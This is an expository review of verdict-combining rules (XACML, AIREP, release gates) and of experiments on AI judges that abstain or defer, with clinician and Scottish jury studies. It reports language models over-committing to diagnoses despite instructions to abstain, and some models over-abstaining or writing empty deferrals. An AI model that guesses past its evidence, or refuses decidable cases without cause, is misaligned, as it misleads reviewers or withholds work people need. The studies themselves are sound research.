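XACML handles questions such as whether an employee may open a file. Its four answers are "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" when no rule covers the request, and "Indeterminate" when the software cannot decide. Whoever writes a policy chooses an algorithm for combining the answers from several rules.

Under the "deny-overrides" algorithm, a single denial makes the result "Deny". If no rule denies the request, the result depends on what each undecided rule could have returned. OASIS writes "Indeterminate{D}" for a rule that could have denied the request but not permitted it, "Indeterminate{P}" for the reverse, and "Indeterminate{DP}" for a rule that could have done either. Suppose one rule permits a request and another fails. The result is "Permit" if the failed rule could only have permitted the request, because its failure made no difference, and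 "Indeterminate" if it could have denied the request.

The software skips any rule that is "NotApplicable". If the release gate's ten checks were XACML policies and two broke down, the result would be undecided. If the software instead classed those two as not applicable, the result would stay at "Permit". The software must therefore not class a check as not applicable when it should have run.

Two other algorithms always give a definite answer. "Permit-unless-deny" permits a request unless something denies it, so it has the same weakness as counting failures and permits a request when the list of rules is empty. "Deny-unless-permit" permits a request if any rule does and otherwise denies it. If applied directly to the ten checks, it would let one pass outweigh nine failures. OASIS considers it particularly useful at the top level of a policy. There it could turn an "Indeterminate" result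 from "deny-overrides" into a denial.

XACML also lets the requester resolve some undecided answers. When the software lacks a fact about the request, it can return the name of that fact so the requester can supply it and try again. The software may not list a fact the requester has already supplied, so, as OASIS points out, it must eventually permit the request, deny it, or return a different reason for the undecided answer. A release gate could use the same rule to keep a vendor and a reviewer from going back and forth over documents indefinitely.

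### Two designs from 2026

Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposed a format for recording what happens after an AI system makes a decision. One record might show that the system authorised an action, another that a program carried it out. Software then checks whether the records agree, and each check returns one of five states:

- SATISFIED: the records meet the condition.
- FAILURE: the records break the condition or report a failure.
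- MISSING: a necessary record is absent.
- NOT_EVALUATED: something the check depends on is invalid, unresolved or ambiguous.
- INDETERMINATE: the records are available but do not settle the answer, for instance because they report incompatible outcomes and nothing shows which came first.

The summary is FAILURE if any check failed, INCOMPLETE if any check has one of the last three states, and otherwise SATISFIED. Abak keeps each check's result alongside the summary, so a reader can see why a case is incomplete.

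Taken literally, this rule also returns SATISFIED for an empty list of checks. Abak partly prevents this with a check on whether an instruction reached every system it was meant to reach. If nobody supplies a list of those systems, the check stays NOT_EVALUATED, however complete the other records are. The summary then cannot be SATISFIED as long as that check is included.

Zhao and colleagues, who evaluated methods for editing a language model's stored facts, give the combined result the first verdict that applies in the order FAIL, UNDEFINED, INCONCLUSIVE, PASS. Any failure makes the result FAIL. Otherwise, a missing or invalid measurement makes it UNDEFINED, and if every measurement is valid, any unresolved one makes it INCONCLUSIVE. Ranking UNDEFINED ahead of INCONCLUSIVE seems sensible, since more data may settle an inconclusive measurement but will not replace a missing one.

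A pass can enter the total without any evidence. Zhao and colleagues, for example, count the cost requirement as a PASS if a team has set no budget, so that it does not affect the other results. They warn readers not to take this as evidence that the method meets a budget nobody stated. Leaving the requirement off the list would avoid this misreading.

The table shows what each design would do with the two checks that never ran, assuming the other eight pass.

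| Design | Recorded state of the two checks | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| TTCN-3 | inconc | inconc |
| TTCN-3 | none | pass |
| XACML, deny-overrides | Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate |
| XACML, deny-overrides | NotApplicable | Permit |
| AIREP | MISSING or NOT_EVALUATED | INCOMPLETE |
| Zhao and colleagues | UNDEFINED | UNDEFINED |

In all four designs, if any check fails, the summary shows only the failure and leaves out any undecided results. A team that sees only "fail" may fix the fault and rerun the gate before learning that two other checks need a new test machine. The team should therefore receive the individual results along with the overall result.

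### Empty submissions and incomplete audits

A combining rule can only work with the states it receives, so someone has to decide which cases count as undecided. *Bounded Loops* mainly argues that when a checker cannot read a file, the right response depends on who was responsible for that file. If the agent was supposed to produce it, the checker should reject the work and tell the agent what is wrong. If the file is the checker's own reference data, another attempt by the agent cannot help, and the run should stop. The two files could be identical byte for byte, so the checker cannot tell the cases apart from the error. The developer can settle who is responsible beforehand by listing the files the agent may not change.

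This is why an empty submission has to get a definite verdict, normally a rejection. The developers had let 24 of their checkers report that they could not judge when the agent's work was empty, meaningless or malformed. In use, this ended runs that the agent might have rescued with another attempt. It also distorted tests of the checkers. Of 233 deliberately damaged submissions, 84 came back as "not judged" and dropped out of the denominator, leaving an error rate that looked perfect.

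A checker that looks only for faults can pass something it never examined, even when a definite verdict is required. One checker in the collection, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations in the style of those on its reference list. It therefore never examined an invented citation from an unfamiliar series of law reports, and the document passed. The developers found 47 checkers that could pass when the thing under test was absent, all in code that had already passed review. Such a checker also needs to confirm that the thing exists and that it has examined it.

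Case uses a different rule for audits of record systems. These audits compare an organisation's stated rule for when two records refer to the same thing with the rule its software applies. Case treats an "indeterminate" part of the system as if nobody had examined it. The whole system fails if any part fails, and passes only if every examined part passes.

An organisation might try to avoid this by removing the indeterminate parts from the list and reporting a pass on the others. Case answers that a pass covers only what the auditor examined. To extend it to the whole system, someone must also claim that the list is complete, which the audit cannot prove.

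Even a pass on every part can be temporary. Case proves that new entries in a system's history can turn a pass into a fail even if the existing records and the software do not change. The entries may show that two records the software treats as different refer to the same thing. New entries cannot undo a fail if the records and the software's treatment of them stay the same. A three-valued monitor would therefore stay undecided where Case's audit returns a pass, unless nothing more could be added to the history.

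The two rules conflict when the party under evaluation controls the missing evidence. Under the ownership rule in *Bounded Loops*, a vendor who has to supply a log and does not should fail. Under Case's rule, the result is indeterminate, even if the vendor is withholding the log as a trade secret. Neither rule allows a pass. The better choice between the two verdicts probably depends on whether the vendor agreed beforehand to provide the log. If so, its absence is a breach and a fail is fair. If the law forbids disclosure, a fail would be a claim about the system that nobody has established.

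### Whether extra states are worth the complexity

One objection to all these designs is that extra states make a system harder to build correctly, and that the person or program receiving the result will reduce them to pass or fail anyway.

The history of XACML supports the first part. In 2011, someone revising the draft for OASIS noticed that its general text on "Indeterminate" contradicted its own definitions of "and" and "or". The final version adds "unless otherwise specified". Ramli, Nielson and Nielson rewrote the standard's rules in formal notation because they thought the English text led to misinterpretation and ambiguity. Abak's project made a similar mistake in its test material. A signature check had never run because the signer's revoked key had already settled the outcome, but the expected result for that check was PASS. An outside developer's program returned NOT_EVALUATED,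 and the mismatch exposed the error. If only pass and fail had been available, the program could not have reported the result accurately.

Good evidence also suggests that systems that use these results later discard the extra states. XACML itself merges its three kinds of "Indeterminate" into one in its final answer. OASIS says that many web servers treat "NotApplicable" as permission, and warns that an unusual spelling of a web address could then get past the rule meant to block it.

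A release either goes out or does not, so someone eventually has to reduce the possible verdicts to two. Whether this is safe depends on which verdict the next program checks for. One ETSI sample program continues only if the previous test's verdict is "pass" and otherwise starts a recovery test, so it never treats an inconclusive verdict as a pass. Another sets the verdict to "fail" if a component's verdict is "fail" and to "pass" otherwise. An inconclusive component still makes the whole test case inconclusive, because the test system also counts the component's own verdict, but if the component never reached a verdict, the test case can pass.

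A program that acts only on an explicit pass also handles states that its author didn't anticipate. OASIS requires software that enforces XACML decisions to deny access unless it receives an explicit "Permit". In a release gate, the same rule would block every undecided release until someone made an exception.

The objection is stronger against a long list of overall verdicts than against adding a third verdict. Pass, fail and undecided are enough to combine most results, and the reason for an undecided result can be passed along separately. TTCN-3 works roughly this way, since each component stores a written reason that has no effect on the overall verdict. But when a new verdict replaces an old one, it also erases the old reason. A gate that kept every reason would let the team see whether to repair a machine, collect more data or ask an expert. It is unclear how well people would use this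 information, and Abak acknowledges that the measurements of AIREP did not cover its usability for operators.

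## Benchmark experiments on AI judges that may abstain

Researchers have tested how well AI judges recognise the cases they should leave undecided. They usually report coverage, which is the share of cases that get a definite verdict, and the accepted-verdict error rate, which is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. A judge can often lower its error rate by abstaining more, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

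### A guarantee for the verdicts a judge keeps

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) appears to be the first paper to give abstaining AI judges a statistical guarantee. Its judges compare two answers to the same request, and a verdict counts as right if most human annotators prefer the same answer. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the method looks for a confidence threshold above which the judge's verdicts meet that target, using a calibration set of about 500 pairs that people have already judged.

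Jung and colleagues set the threshold for accepting a judge's verdicts by requiring an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate, and not just the observed rate, to be below 10%. On pairs of summaries, the accepted verdicts reached the target of 90% agreement on new pairs in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the 90% of splits they had aimed for. A simpler rule, which takes the lowest threshold at which the judge reaches 90% agreement on the calibration set, met the target in only 47.5% of splits with GPT-4, because a threshold that just reaches 90% on 500 pairs has often done so by luck. Coverage was 55.7% with their method, slightly below the 57.7% for GPT-4 with the simpler rule.

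The judge's confidence also has to reflect how often it is right. Jung and colleagues simulated five annotators by prompting each judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the results. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. On one set of chatbot answers, this method reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy from about 22 percentage points to under 10.

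They also arranged the judges in a cascade. A cheap model judges each case first, and the case goes to a stronger model if confidence is too low. If confidence is still too low at GPT-4, the last judge, the system abstains. On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the cascade gave verdicts on 63% of pairs, and GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the verdicts. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

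The pairs on which the cascade abstained were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the others. Some of the abstentions therefore probably occurred because the question had no clear answer, and a more capable judge would not resolve those cases.

### Searching the web before abstaining

An AI judge may also be unsure because it doesn't know a fact that it could look up. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, gave judges a factual question and another model's answer to it, without the correct answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. Their procedure has five steps:

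1. The judge answers from memory. Its uncertainty is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives to "true". This is 0.69 when p is 50% and about 0.06 when p is 99%.
2. If the uncertainty is no higher than a first threshold, the verdict stands.
3. Otherwise the software searches the web for the question and gives the judge the top three results, and the judge answers again.
4. If the new uncertainty is no higher than a second threshold, the new verdict stands.
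5. Otherwise the judge abstains.

To set the thresholds, Badshah and colleagues ran the judge on 1,000 questions with known answers, both with and without web results. For each pair of thresholds, they counted how many verdicts the system would have accepted and how many of those were wrong. They used these counts to calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound, the same kind of upper bound on the true error rate that was about 3% after 100 clean runs. With 80 errors in 500 accepted verdicts, the observed rate is 16% and the 95% bound is about 19%, so the thresholds would qualify for a 20% error target. They would not qualify with 8 errors in 50, because the bound rises to about 27% even though the observed rate is the same. Among the qualifying pairs, the method picks the one with the highest coverage.

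The table gives some of the results at a 20% target, for answers written by the small model Qwen3-8B.

| Question set | Judge | Coverage from memory only | Coverage with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Qwen3-8B | 7% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 85% |
| PopQA | Qwen3-4B | 4% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B | 87% | 100% |

The gains were smaller when the judges assessed a stronger model's answers. On NQ-Open, Qwen3-8B's coverage of answers from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rose from 22% to 47%.

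A 20% error target is not very demanding, since Qwen3-8B would have been wrong 21% of the time if it had used web results for every NQ-Open question and never abstained. Abstaining on 18% of the questions reduced the system's error rate only to about 18%. Its coverage fell to 24% at a 15% target, 2% at a 10% target and zero at 5%. At the 5% target, no judge covered more than 2% of either NQ-Open or HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

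Coverage can fall abruptly to zero because, to qualify at 5%, a pair of thresholds needs at least 59 accepted verdicts with no errors, or 93 with one. If the judge's most confident verdicts contain more errors than that, the system cannot start accepting verdicts. A better measure of uncertainty can help. Badshah and colleagues also trained an add-on to predict, from the judge's internal state, whether its verdict was correct. This raised Qwen3-8B's coverage at the 5% target from zero to 71% on PopQA, but coverage reached only 2% on NQ-Open and HotpotQA.

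Part of the gain from web search may come from the second prompt rather than the evidence. In a control experiment, the judge got the second prompt with the space for search results left empty. On HotpotQA at the 20% target, coverage was 5% from memory, 57% with the empty prompt and 74% with real results. About three quarters of the improvement appeared without any evidence. The paper credits the retrieved evidence with the gain and does not discuss this figure. It reports no such control for NQ-Open, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 7% to 82% is due to the search.

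The guarantee also depends on how the researchers decided which answers were correct. In the main experiments, another language model compared each answer with a reference. When they required an exact text match instead, Qwen3-14B's coverage of NQ-Open at a 15% target fell from 56% to zero, because correct answers worded differently counted as wrong. A team that calibrates a judge against another model's labels gets a guarantee of agreement with that model.

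Web results change over time, which could also undermine the thresholds. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for two of the question sets about three months later. Many of the pages were different, but average error rates stayed below the targets and coverage changed by at most about six percentage points. The team advises recalibrating whenever the task, the judge or the model under evaluation changes.

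### Why searching for thresholds weakens the guarantee

If a pair of thresholds is fixed in advance, there is at most a 5% chance that its true error rate is above the Clopper–Pearson bound. But Badshah and colleagues compare up to a million pairs on the same 1,000 questions and keep the one with the highest coverage, so that pair may have qualified by luck.

Suppose 20 pairs of thresholds all have true error rates just above the target, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to meet it. If the results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one pair appeared to meet the target. The real chance is lower because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same verdicts, but the 95% figure still no longer applies to the pair the search selects.

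The paper's correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, each must qualify with at most a 0.000005% chance of error. The guarantee then holds for every pair at once, including the winner. The table shows how this affects coverage for the Qwen3-8B judge.

| Question set | Target | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 20% | 82% | 5% |
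| HotpotQA | 20% | 74% | 30% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| PopQA | 10% | 87% | 0% |

Badshah and colleagues use the uncorrected thresholds for their main results. They argue that the correction is much too strict because it treats the pairs as if they had little in common, and that a valid method could achieve coverage closer to the uncorrected figures. In their favour, the average error rate was at or below the target in every setting they tried. However, the guarantee concerns how often a single calibration misses the target, and an average error rate of 18% across 100 splits can include some splits above 20%. Jung and colleagues tested their guarantee more directly by counting the splits that met the target.

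Jung and colleagues also avoid the correction, by testing thresholds in a fixed order from strictest to loosest and stopping when the bound exceeds the target. The procedure can end on a threshold that is too loose only if it wrongly accepts the first such threshold in the sequence, and the chance of that is no higher than for a single test.

Pairs of thresholds have no single natural order from strict to loose, but a team could choose a sequence of pairs before seeing the data. It could also use half of the labelled questions to choose a pair and the other half to calculate its bound. The team would then test only one pair, so no correction would be necessary. Using fewer questions for the bound would probably reduce coverage moderately. When Badshah and colleagues cut the calibration set for HotpotQA from 1,000 questions to 500, coverage at the 20% target fell from 74% to 70%.

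### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A cascade can also end with a judge that always decides. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, studied JEV, a commercial judge that returns a label and a probability for each possible label, but no explanation. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI reasoning model. JEV judges each pair of answers in both orders, and the system averages the probabilities. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system accepts JEV's verdict. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict, and its own verdict is final.

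Li and colleagues decided in advance how to choose a threshold, then tested the cascade on 1,610 pairs they had not used to choose it. They later ran the cascade live on 570 pairs from two new workloads, chosen because JEV was weak on them. The workloads included mathematics, coding and expert knowledge.

| | Held-out pairs | New workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.90 | 0.95 and 0.99 |
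| Share escalated | 31.5% | 74% |
| Accuracy of JEV alone | 90.9% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy of GPT-6 Astra alone | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy of the cascade | 93.4% | 90.2% |
| Fee compared with GPT-6 Astra alone | 41% | 75.5% |

The cascade could beat the stronger judge on the held-out pairs because the two judges make different mistakes, and JEV tends to be unsure when it is wrong. The escalated pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors. Most of the held-out pairs were also fairly easy. On the 270 pairs from JudgeBench, a harder benchmark, the cascade escalated 65% and scored slightly below GPT-6 Astra, though the difference could be due to chance.

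In a live rerun on 510 of the held-out pairs, the cascade's median time per verdict was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 Astra alone, because JEV settled the typical pair by itself. A pair that JEV could not settle took 2.50 seconds because it had to wait for both judges. On the new workloads, where most pairs needed the second judge, the cascade saved money but almost no time, with a median of 1.87 seconds compared with 1.91 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

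The new workloads needed stricter thresholds, which Li and colleagues chose using 100 labelled pairs from each. They required a cautious estimate of the accuracy lost, not just the observed loss, to stay within two percentage points. In repeated simulations on earlier data, thresholds chosen by the observed loss led to losses above this limit 40–50% of the time. The cautious rule did so about 5% of the time with a similar number of labels.

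A confidence threshold cannot catch errors that the judge makes confidently. RM-Bench varies how elaborately each answer is written. When the better answer was the more elaborate one, JEV was wrong on 1.5% of the pairs where its confidence was at least 0.9. When the worse answer was more elaborate, JEV was wrong on 7.9% of pairs at the same confidence. A cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would have scored 89.1% on these misleading pairs, a point below GPT-6 Astra alone. Matching Astra's score would have required raising the threshold to 0.99 and sending 76% of the pairs to the second judge.

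JEV did much worse on general prose when it had no reference text. It agreed with human labels on whether a response contained invented information only 53.5% of the time, yet its average confidence was 0.91. Its confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold would have helped. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, agreed with the labels 56% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.96. Escalating to such a judge would replace one unreliable verdict with another. An undecided verdict would be more accurate here, but this cascade cannot return one.

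Escalation also can't fix errors that both judges make. JEV made 75 errors on JudgeBench, and GPT-6 Astra made 15 of the same errors. A team should therefore check the second judge on a sample of escalated cases before treating its verdicts as final.

### Over-commitment and over-abstention

An abstaining judge can make two kinds of mistake about when to decide: over-commitment, which is giving a definite verdict when the evidence supports only an undecided one, and over-abstention, which is the reverse. Calibrated abstention means keeping both error rates low.

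Chatrath and colleagues measured over-commitment and over-abstention in their benchmark of hospital record audits. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent must compare the patient's blood creatinine, a sign of kidney function, with an earlier baseline. One measurement showing a large enough rise is sufficient for a yes. If the only measurement shows no rise, the correct verdict is "Lack of Data", because the peak may have come later, and answering no would be over-commitment. If the record has a clear baseline, at least two later measurements and no rise, and the patient has no serious chronic kidney disease, answering "Lack of Data" would be over-abstention.

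All 16 AI systems tested had a higher rate of over-commitment than of over-abstention. The best system gave the correct verdict in 76.1% of cases. Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements, because the reference verdicts are uncertain. Three AI systems with access to the detailed criteria produced the reference verdicts, and all three agreed on only 556 of the 750 cases. Where only two agreed, their verdict stood. Clinicians decided the 11 cases with three different answers and checked a sample of the others.

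Giving a model permission to abstain doesn't ensure that it will. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, built the Safe-Psych benchmark from 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Psychiatrists decided whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis and, if so, at which section it became sufficient. The researchers gave nine language models the complete notes and told them to abstain unless the evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis. Most of the models still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes were insufficient. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, diagnosed more than 90%.

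Mistral-3.1-24B over-committed less, but it abstained on nearly 60% of the sufficient notes. About nine in ten notes were sufficient, so a hospital that sent every note the model abstained on to a psychiatrist would send more than half of all notes unnecessarily. In general, models that over-committed less abstained more often when they should have decided.

Presacan and colleagues also revealed the notes one section at a time, so that a model could ask for more information before deciding. When the prompt asked only for a diagnosis, GPT-5.4 requested more information in only about a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists needed more than the first section. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in fewer than 10%. Diagnoses made before the psychiatrists thought the evidence was sufficient were less accurate than those made on time. Explicit instructions to ask or abstain reduced premature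 diagnoses but led the models to miss many diagnoses.

Prompting alone was not enough to stop the models in the study from over-committing, though newer models may do better. The over-commitment rates are imprecise because only about 9% of the notes were insufficient. Experts find this judgement difficult too. The two psychiatrists disagreed about whether the information was sufficient in almost 10% of cases, about as often as they agreed it was insufficient. The study does not show whether a model failed to notice the gap in the evidence or noticed it and ignored the instruction.

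### How scoring affects abstention

A benchmark's scoring can discourage abstention. If a correct answer earns one point and both errors and abstentions earn zero, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Abstaining on doubtful cases improves the expected score only if errors are penalised more than abstentions, as in Chow's rule. A company that selects models by plain accuracy is therefore likely to favour models that guess.

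Chatrath and colleagues reduce this problem by allowing either of the two undecided verdicts to be the correct answer. But plain accuracy still treats all mistakes alike. Suppose an agent assigns a 45% probability to yes, 40% to "Lack of Data" and 15% to no. Answering yes maximises its expected accuracy, even though yes is probably wrong. A hospital that considers a wrong yes much worse than an unnecessary review would want the agent to defer. The benchmark reports over-commitment and over-abstention separately, so each user can decide how much weight to give each.

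Li and colleagues count any output other than a permitted label as an error. A judge that declined to choose on a pairwise question would therefore score the same as one that chose wrongly. This scoring rule is reasonable for comparing judges that must always decide, but it is little help in identifying which judge would abstain sensibly.

### Deferrals that tell the reviewer nothing

Even a well-timed deferral is of little use if the reviewer can't tell what is missing. de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, tested this at the AI laboratory of Santander, a Spanish bank. They created 300 fictional banking cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts, each with a risk score, a measure of how complete the file was, and any regulatory warnings. Llama 3.1 70B had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each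 case and give its reasons.

In one version, the model received the bank's policy as text and interpreted it on its own. In the other, fixed rules outside the model decided some cases. For example, software deferred any case whose file had a completeness score below 0.15, and declined any case that had both a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions warning. The second version also rejected very short or repetitive reasons from the model and made it choose among several candidate decisions.

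The researchers scored each deferral with a checklist of words and phrases that gave points for naming details of the case and for explaining why those details prevented a decision. A deferral counted as empty if it scored below 0.3 out of 1 on either measure. One empty deferral stated that the case "requires further review due to the complexity of the situation" and that more information might be needed. It did not name any missing documents, so a reviewer would have to start the case from the beginning.

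With the policy as text, 27% of deferrals were empty, compared with 7% under the fixed rules. The improvement came from automatic deferrals, which software wrote from a template giving the completeness score, the minimum required and what would resolve the case. The deferrals the model wrote itself were no better under the fixed rules, and about 41% of them were still empty. The researchers gave every template a perfect score without applying the checklist. The percentages imply that templates accounted for about four in five deferrals under the fixed rules.

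The fixed rules therefore helped by taking clear cases away from the model. In those cases, a template showing which threshold a file missed gives the reviewer something to act on. But the rules don't help with the cases that no simple rule can settle. The model still handles those, and they are where a reviewer most needs a good explanation.

The fall from 27% to 7% was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González attribute this to the small number of deferrals under the text-only policy. Their margin of error suggests there were only about ten, and 3 out of 11 would give 27.3%. When they removed information from the files, the difference was larger (45% against 9%) and statistically significant.

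With that information removed, the version with fixed rules was correct in only 39% of cases, compared with 91% before. The paper concludes that deferral quality can hold up even when accuracy falls. However, the researchers had set the correct answers before they removed the information, so a system that deferred because a file was now incomplete could be marked wrong for a sensible decision. More files also fell below the completeness limits, which produced more templates with automatic perfect scores. Accuracy and deferral quality would therefore have moved apart somewhat even if the system had behaved sensibly throughout.

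A checklist of phrases is a rough measure. A model gets points for including a number, writing more than 30 words and using "specifically", so it could score well without identifying the missing evidence. A better test would give the deferrals to reviewers and measure how often and how quickly they resolve the cases.

### What happens after the judge abstains

Most of these experiments end when the judge abstains or another model takes over. Badshah and colleagues label the remaining cases for human review but state that they did not carry out the review. Jung and colleagues leave such cases out of the evaluated results. In the Santander experiment, no reviewer received the deferred cases. The reported error rates therefore cover only the verdicts the systems accepted, and the error rate of the whole process, including the reviewers, is unknown.

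People disagreed more about the pairs on which the system from Jung and colleagues abstained, so reviewers may do worse on abstained cases than on an ordinary sample. A company that assumes they will do equally well on both will probably underestimate the remaining errors.

The experiments mostly leave out waiting time too. Li and colleagues measured it, but only for a second AI judge that answers within seconds. With human reviewers, the choice of error target largely determines the workload. If a company used the Qwen3-8B judge on 1,000 answers a day and got the same coverage as on NQ-Open, it would send 180 answers a day to reviewers at a 20% error target and 760 at 15%. With the 20% target and the strict correction for the threshold search, it would send 950. A team that can review 200 cases a day could handle the first workload, but its backlog would grow every day under either of the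 others.

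## Experiments on clinicians, jurors and forensic examiners

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states that measured how well people decide the cases that an AI leaves undecided. Other researchers have studied people who can return an undecided verdict themselves, including mock jurors in Scotland and examiners who compare marks on bullets.

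### Clinicians who receive a deferral

The clinicians read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have several of these or none, and each condition needs a different drug, so the clinicians had three treatment decisions to make in every case.

Each clinician worked through nine cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. In the other six, an AI model gave each condition a score from 0 to 100, and three of these cases included at least one probably misleading score. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those misleading scores, but saw the rest. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting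 data.

The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's score was misleading.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who got the drug | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who did not get the drug | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Misleading scores lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and deferring recovered five of them. Accuracy was then 55%, against 62% without the misleading scores, a difference that was not statistically significant. Deferring prevented nearly all the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Missed treatments still rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may do more harm in this illness than giving an unnecessary one.

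These results contradict the assumption, behind most simulations of people working with AI, that people treat a deferred case as if no AI were involved. Researchers usually collect decisions from people and from the AI separately, then use the person's unaided decision wherever the AI would have deferred. A simulation of this experiment would have predicted 62% accuracy and 31% missed treatments on the deferred conditions, which is better than the clinicians did. A team that sets its deferral threshold using reviewers' unaided accuracy may therefore defer too often.

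It is unclear why the clinicians missed more treatments. Before they could continue, those in the deferral group had to confirm that a deferring AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Some may still have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions, which could happen only when a system answers some questions about a case and defers on others. In an earlier wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues, participants saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and deferring did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. A release report with nine definite results and one undecided result is more like what the clinicians saw, and a reviewer might neglect the undecided one in the same way.

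The evidence for this effect is weaker than it appears from the treatment figures. The main outcome in the registered plan was diagnostic accuracy, which was 63% without AI, 53% with misleading scores and 62% when the AI deferred. By that measure, deferring avoided almost all the loss of accuracy. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant. All the clinicians also did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference.

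Experience with such tools may matter too. With deferral, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference properly, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

The cases were written vignettes in an online survey that took about 20 minutes, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Clinicians might be more careful or more hurried on a ward.

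The deferral mechanism was also unrealistically good. Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 scores, and about a tenth of those withheld were correct. A real system has to guess which of its predictions are wrong, so it would show some misleading scores and withhold more of the useful ones. As intended, the design does separate people's reactions to a deferral from the quality of the deferral mechanism.

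For the other 107 scores, 91% of which were correct, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when clinicians saw every score and 83% in the deferral group. Weighting the two sets by size gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with deferral. Deferral was therefore probably the best of the three options overall, even though clinicians did worse on the deferred conditions than they would have without AI.

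### Scotland's "not proven"

The clinicians had to decide every case, even when the AI deferred. Until recently, Scottish juries could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". The last two were both acquittals, but "not proven" let jurors express doubt in the verdict itself.

The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* describes the third verdict as a historical accident. In the early 17th century, Scottish juries stopped ruling on guilt and declared individual facts "proven" or "not proven", leaving the judge to draw the conclusion. A trial in 1728 re-established their right to find an accused person not guilty, but juries kept using "not proven" as a second form of acquittal. No statute or court decision defined it, and judges did not explain how it differed from "not guilty". Israel also distinguishes a full acquittal from one based on doubt, and Italy had a similar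 distinction until its reform of 1988.

"Not proven" was a non-verdict that closed the case, because nobody was required to gather more evidence or review the case by a set date. Since 2011, prosecutors have been able to ask for a second trial in limited circumstances, such as after a confession, but this applied equally to "not proven" and "not guilty" acquittals.

Some jurors mistook "not proven" for a deferral. In the Scottish Government study, 26% of the mock jurors who could return that verdict thought the accused could be tried again after it, and 20% thought the same of "not guilty", even though the judge had told them that neither verdict allowed a second trial. Among all the mock jurors, including those who never heard that instruction, the figures were 41% and 23%.

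Jurors broadly agreed on when to use the "not proven" verdict. When asked what a jury should do if it thinks the accused is guilty but the evidence does not prove it beyond reasonable doubt, 70% chose "not proven" and 12% chose "not guilty". In a system with two verdicts, "not guilty" covers both this situation and a belief that the accused is innocent.

### Where the votes for "not proven" come from

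The "not proven" option changes who is convicted if jurors who choose it would otherwise have chosen "guilty", but only relabels acquittals if they would have chosen "not guilty". To test which happens, researchers have shown the same mock trial to two groups, one choosing between two verdicts and the other among three.

Smithson, Deady and Gracik (2007), in *Guilty, not guilty, or …?*, concluded that people mostly choose the "not proven" option in place of "not guilty". In one of their studies, 104 people read about a murder trial and a civil negligence case and gave individual verdicts, once with each of two sets of options. People who chose "not proven" gave middling estimates of the probability of guilt and found the decision harder than people who chose any other verdict.

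Hope and colleagues (2008) ran two studies. In the first, 104 people read a summary of a sexual assault trial, and the difference in acquittals between those offered two verdicts and those offered three was not statistically significant. In the second, 28 small juries considered an assault case with weak, moderate or strong evidence. Fewer jurors favoured conviction when they had three verdicts, but the number of verdicts was associated with the outcome only when the evidence was moderate, probably because jurors have little use for a middle option when the evidence clearly favours one side.

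In a 2019 study by Curley and colleagues, 128 people, mostly students, listened to two short recordings about homicide cases. They returned fewer "not guilty" verdicts when "not proven" was available, but convictions did not change significantly. In *Lee Curley writes for The Conversation*, Curley took this as evidence that the third verdict was not giving guilty people an extra chance of acquittal.

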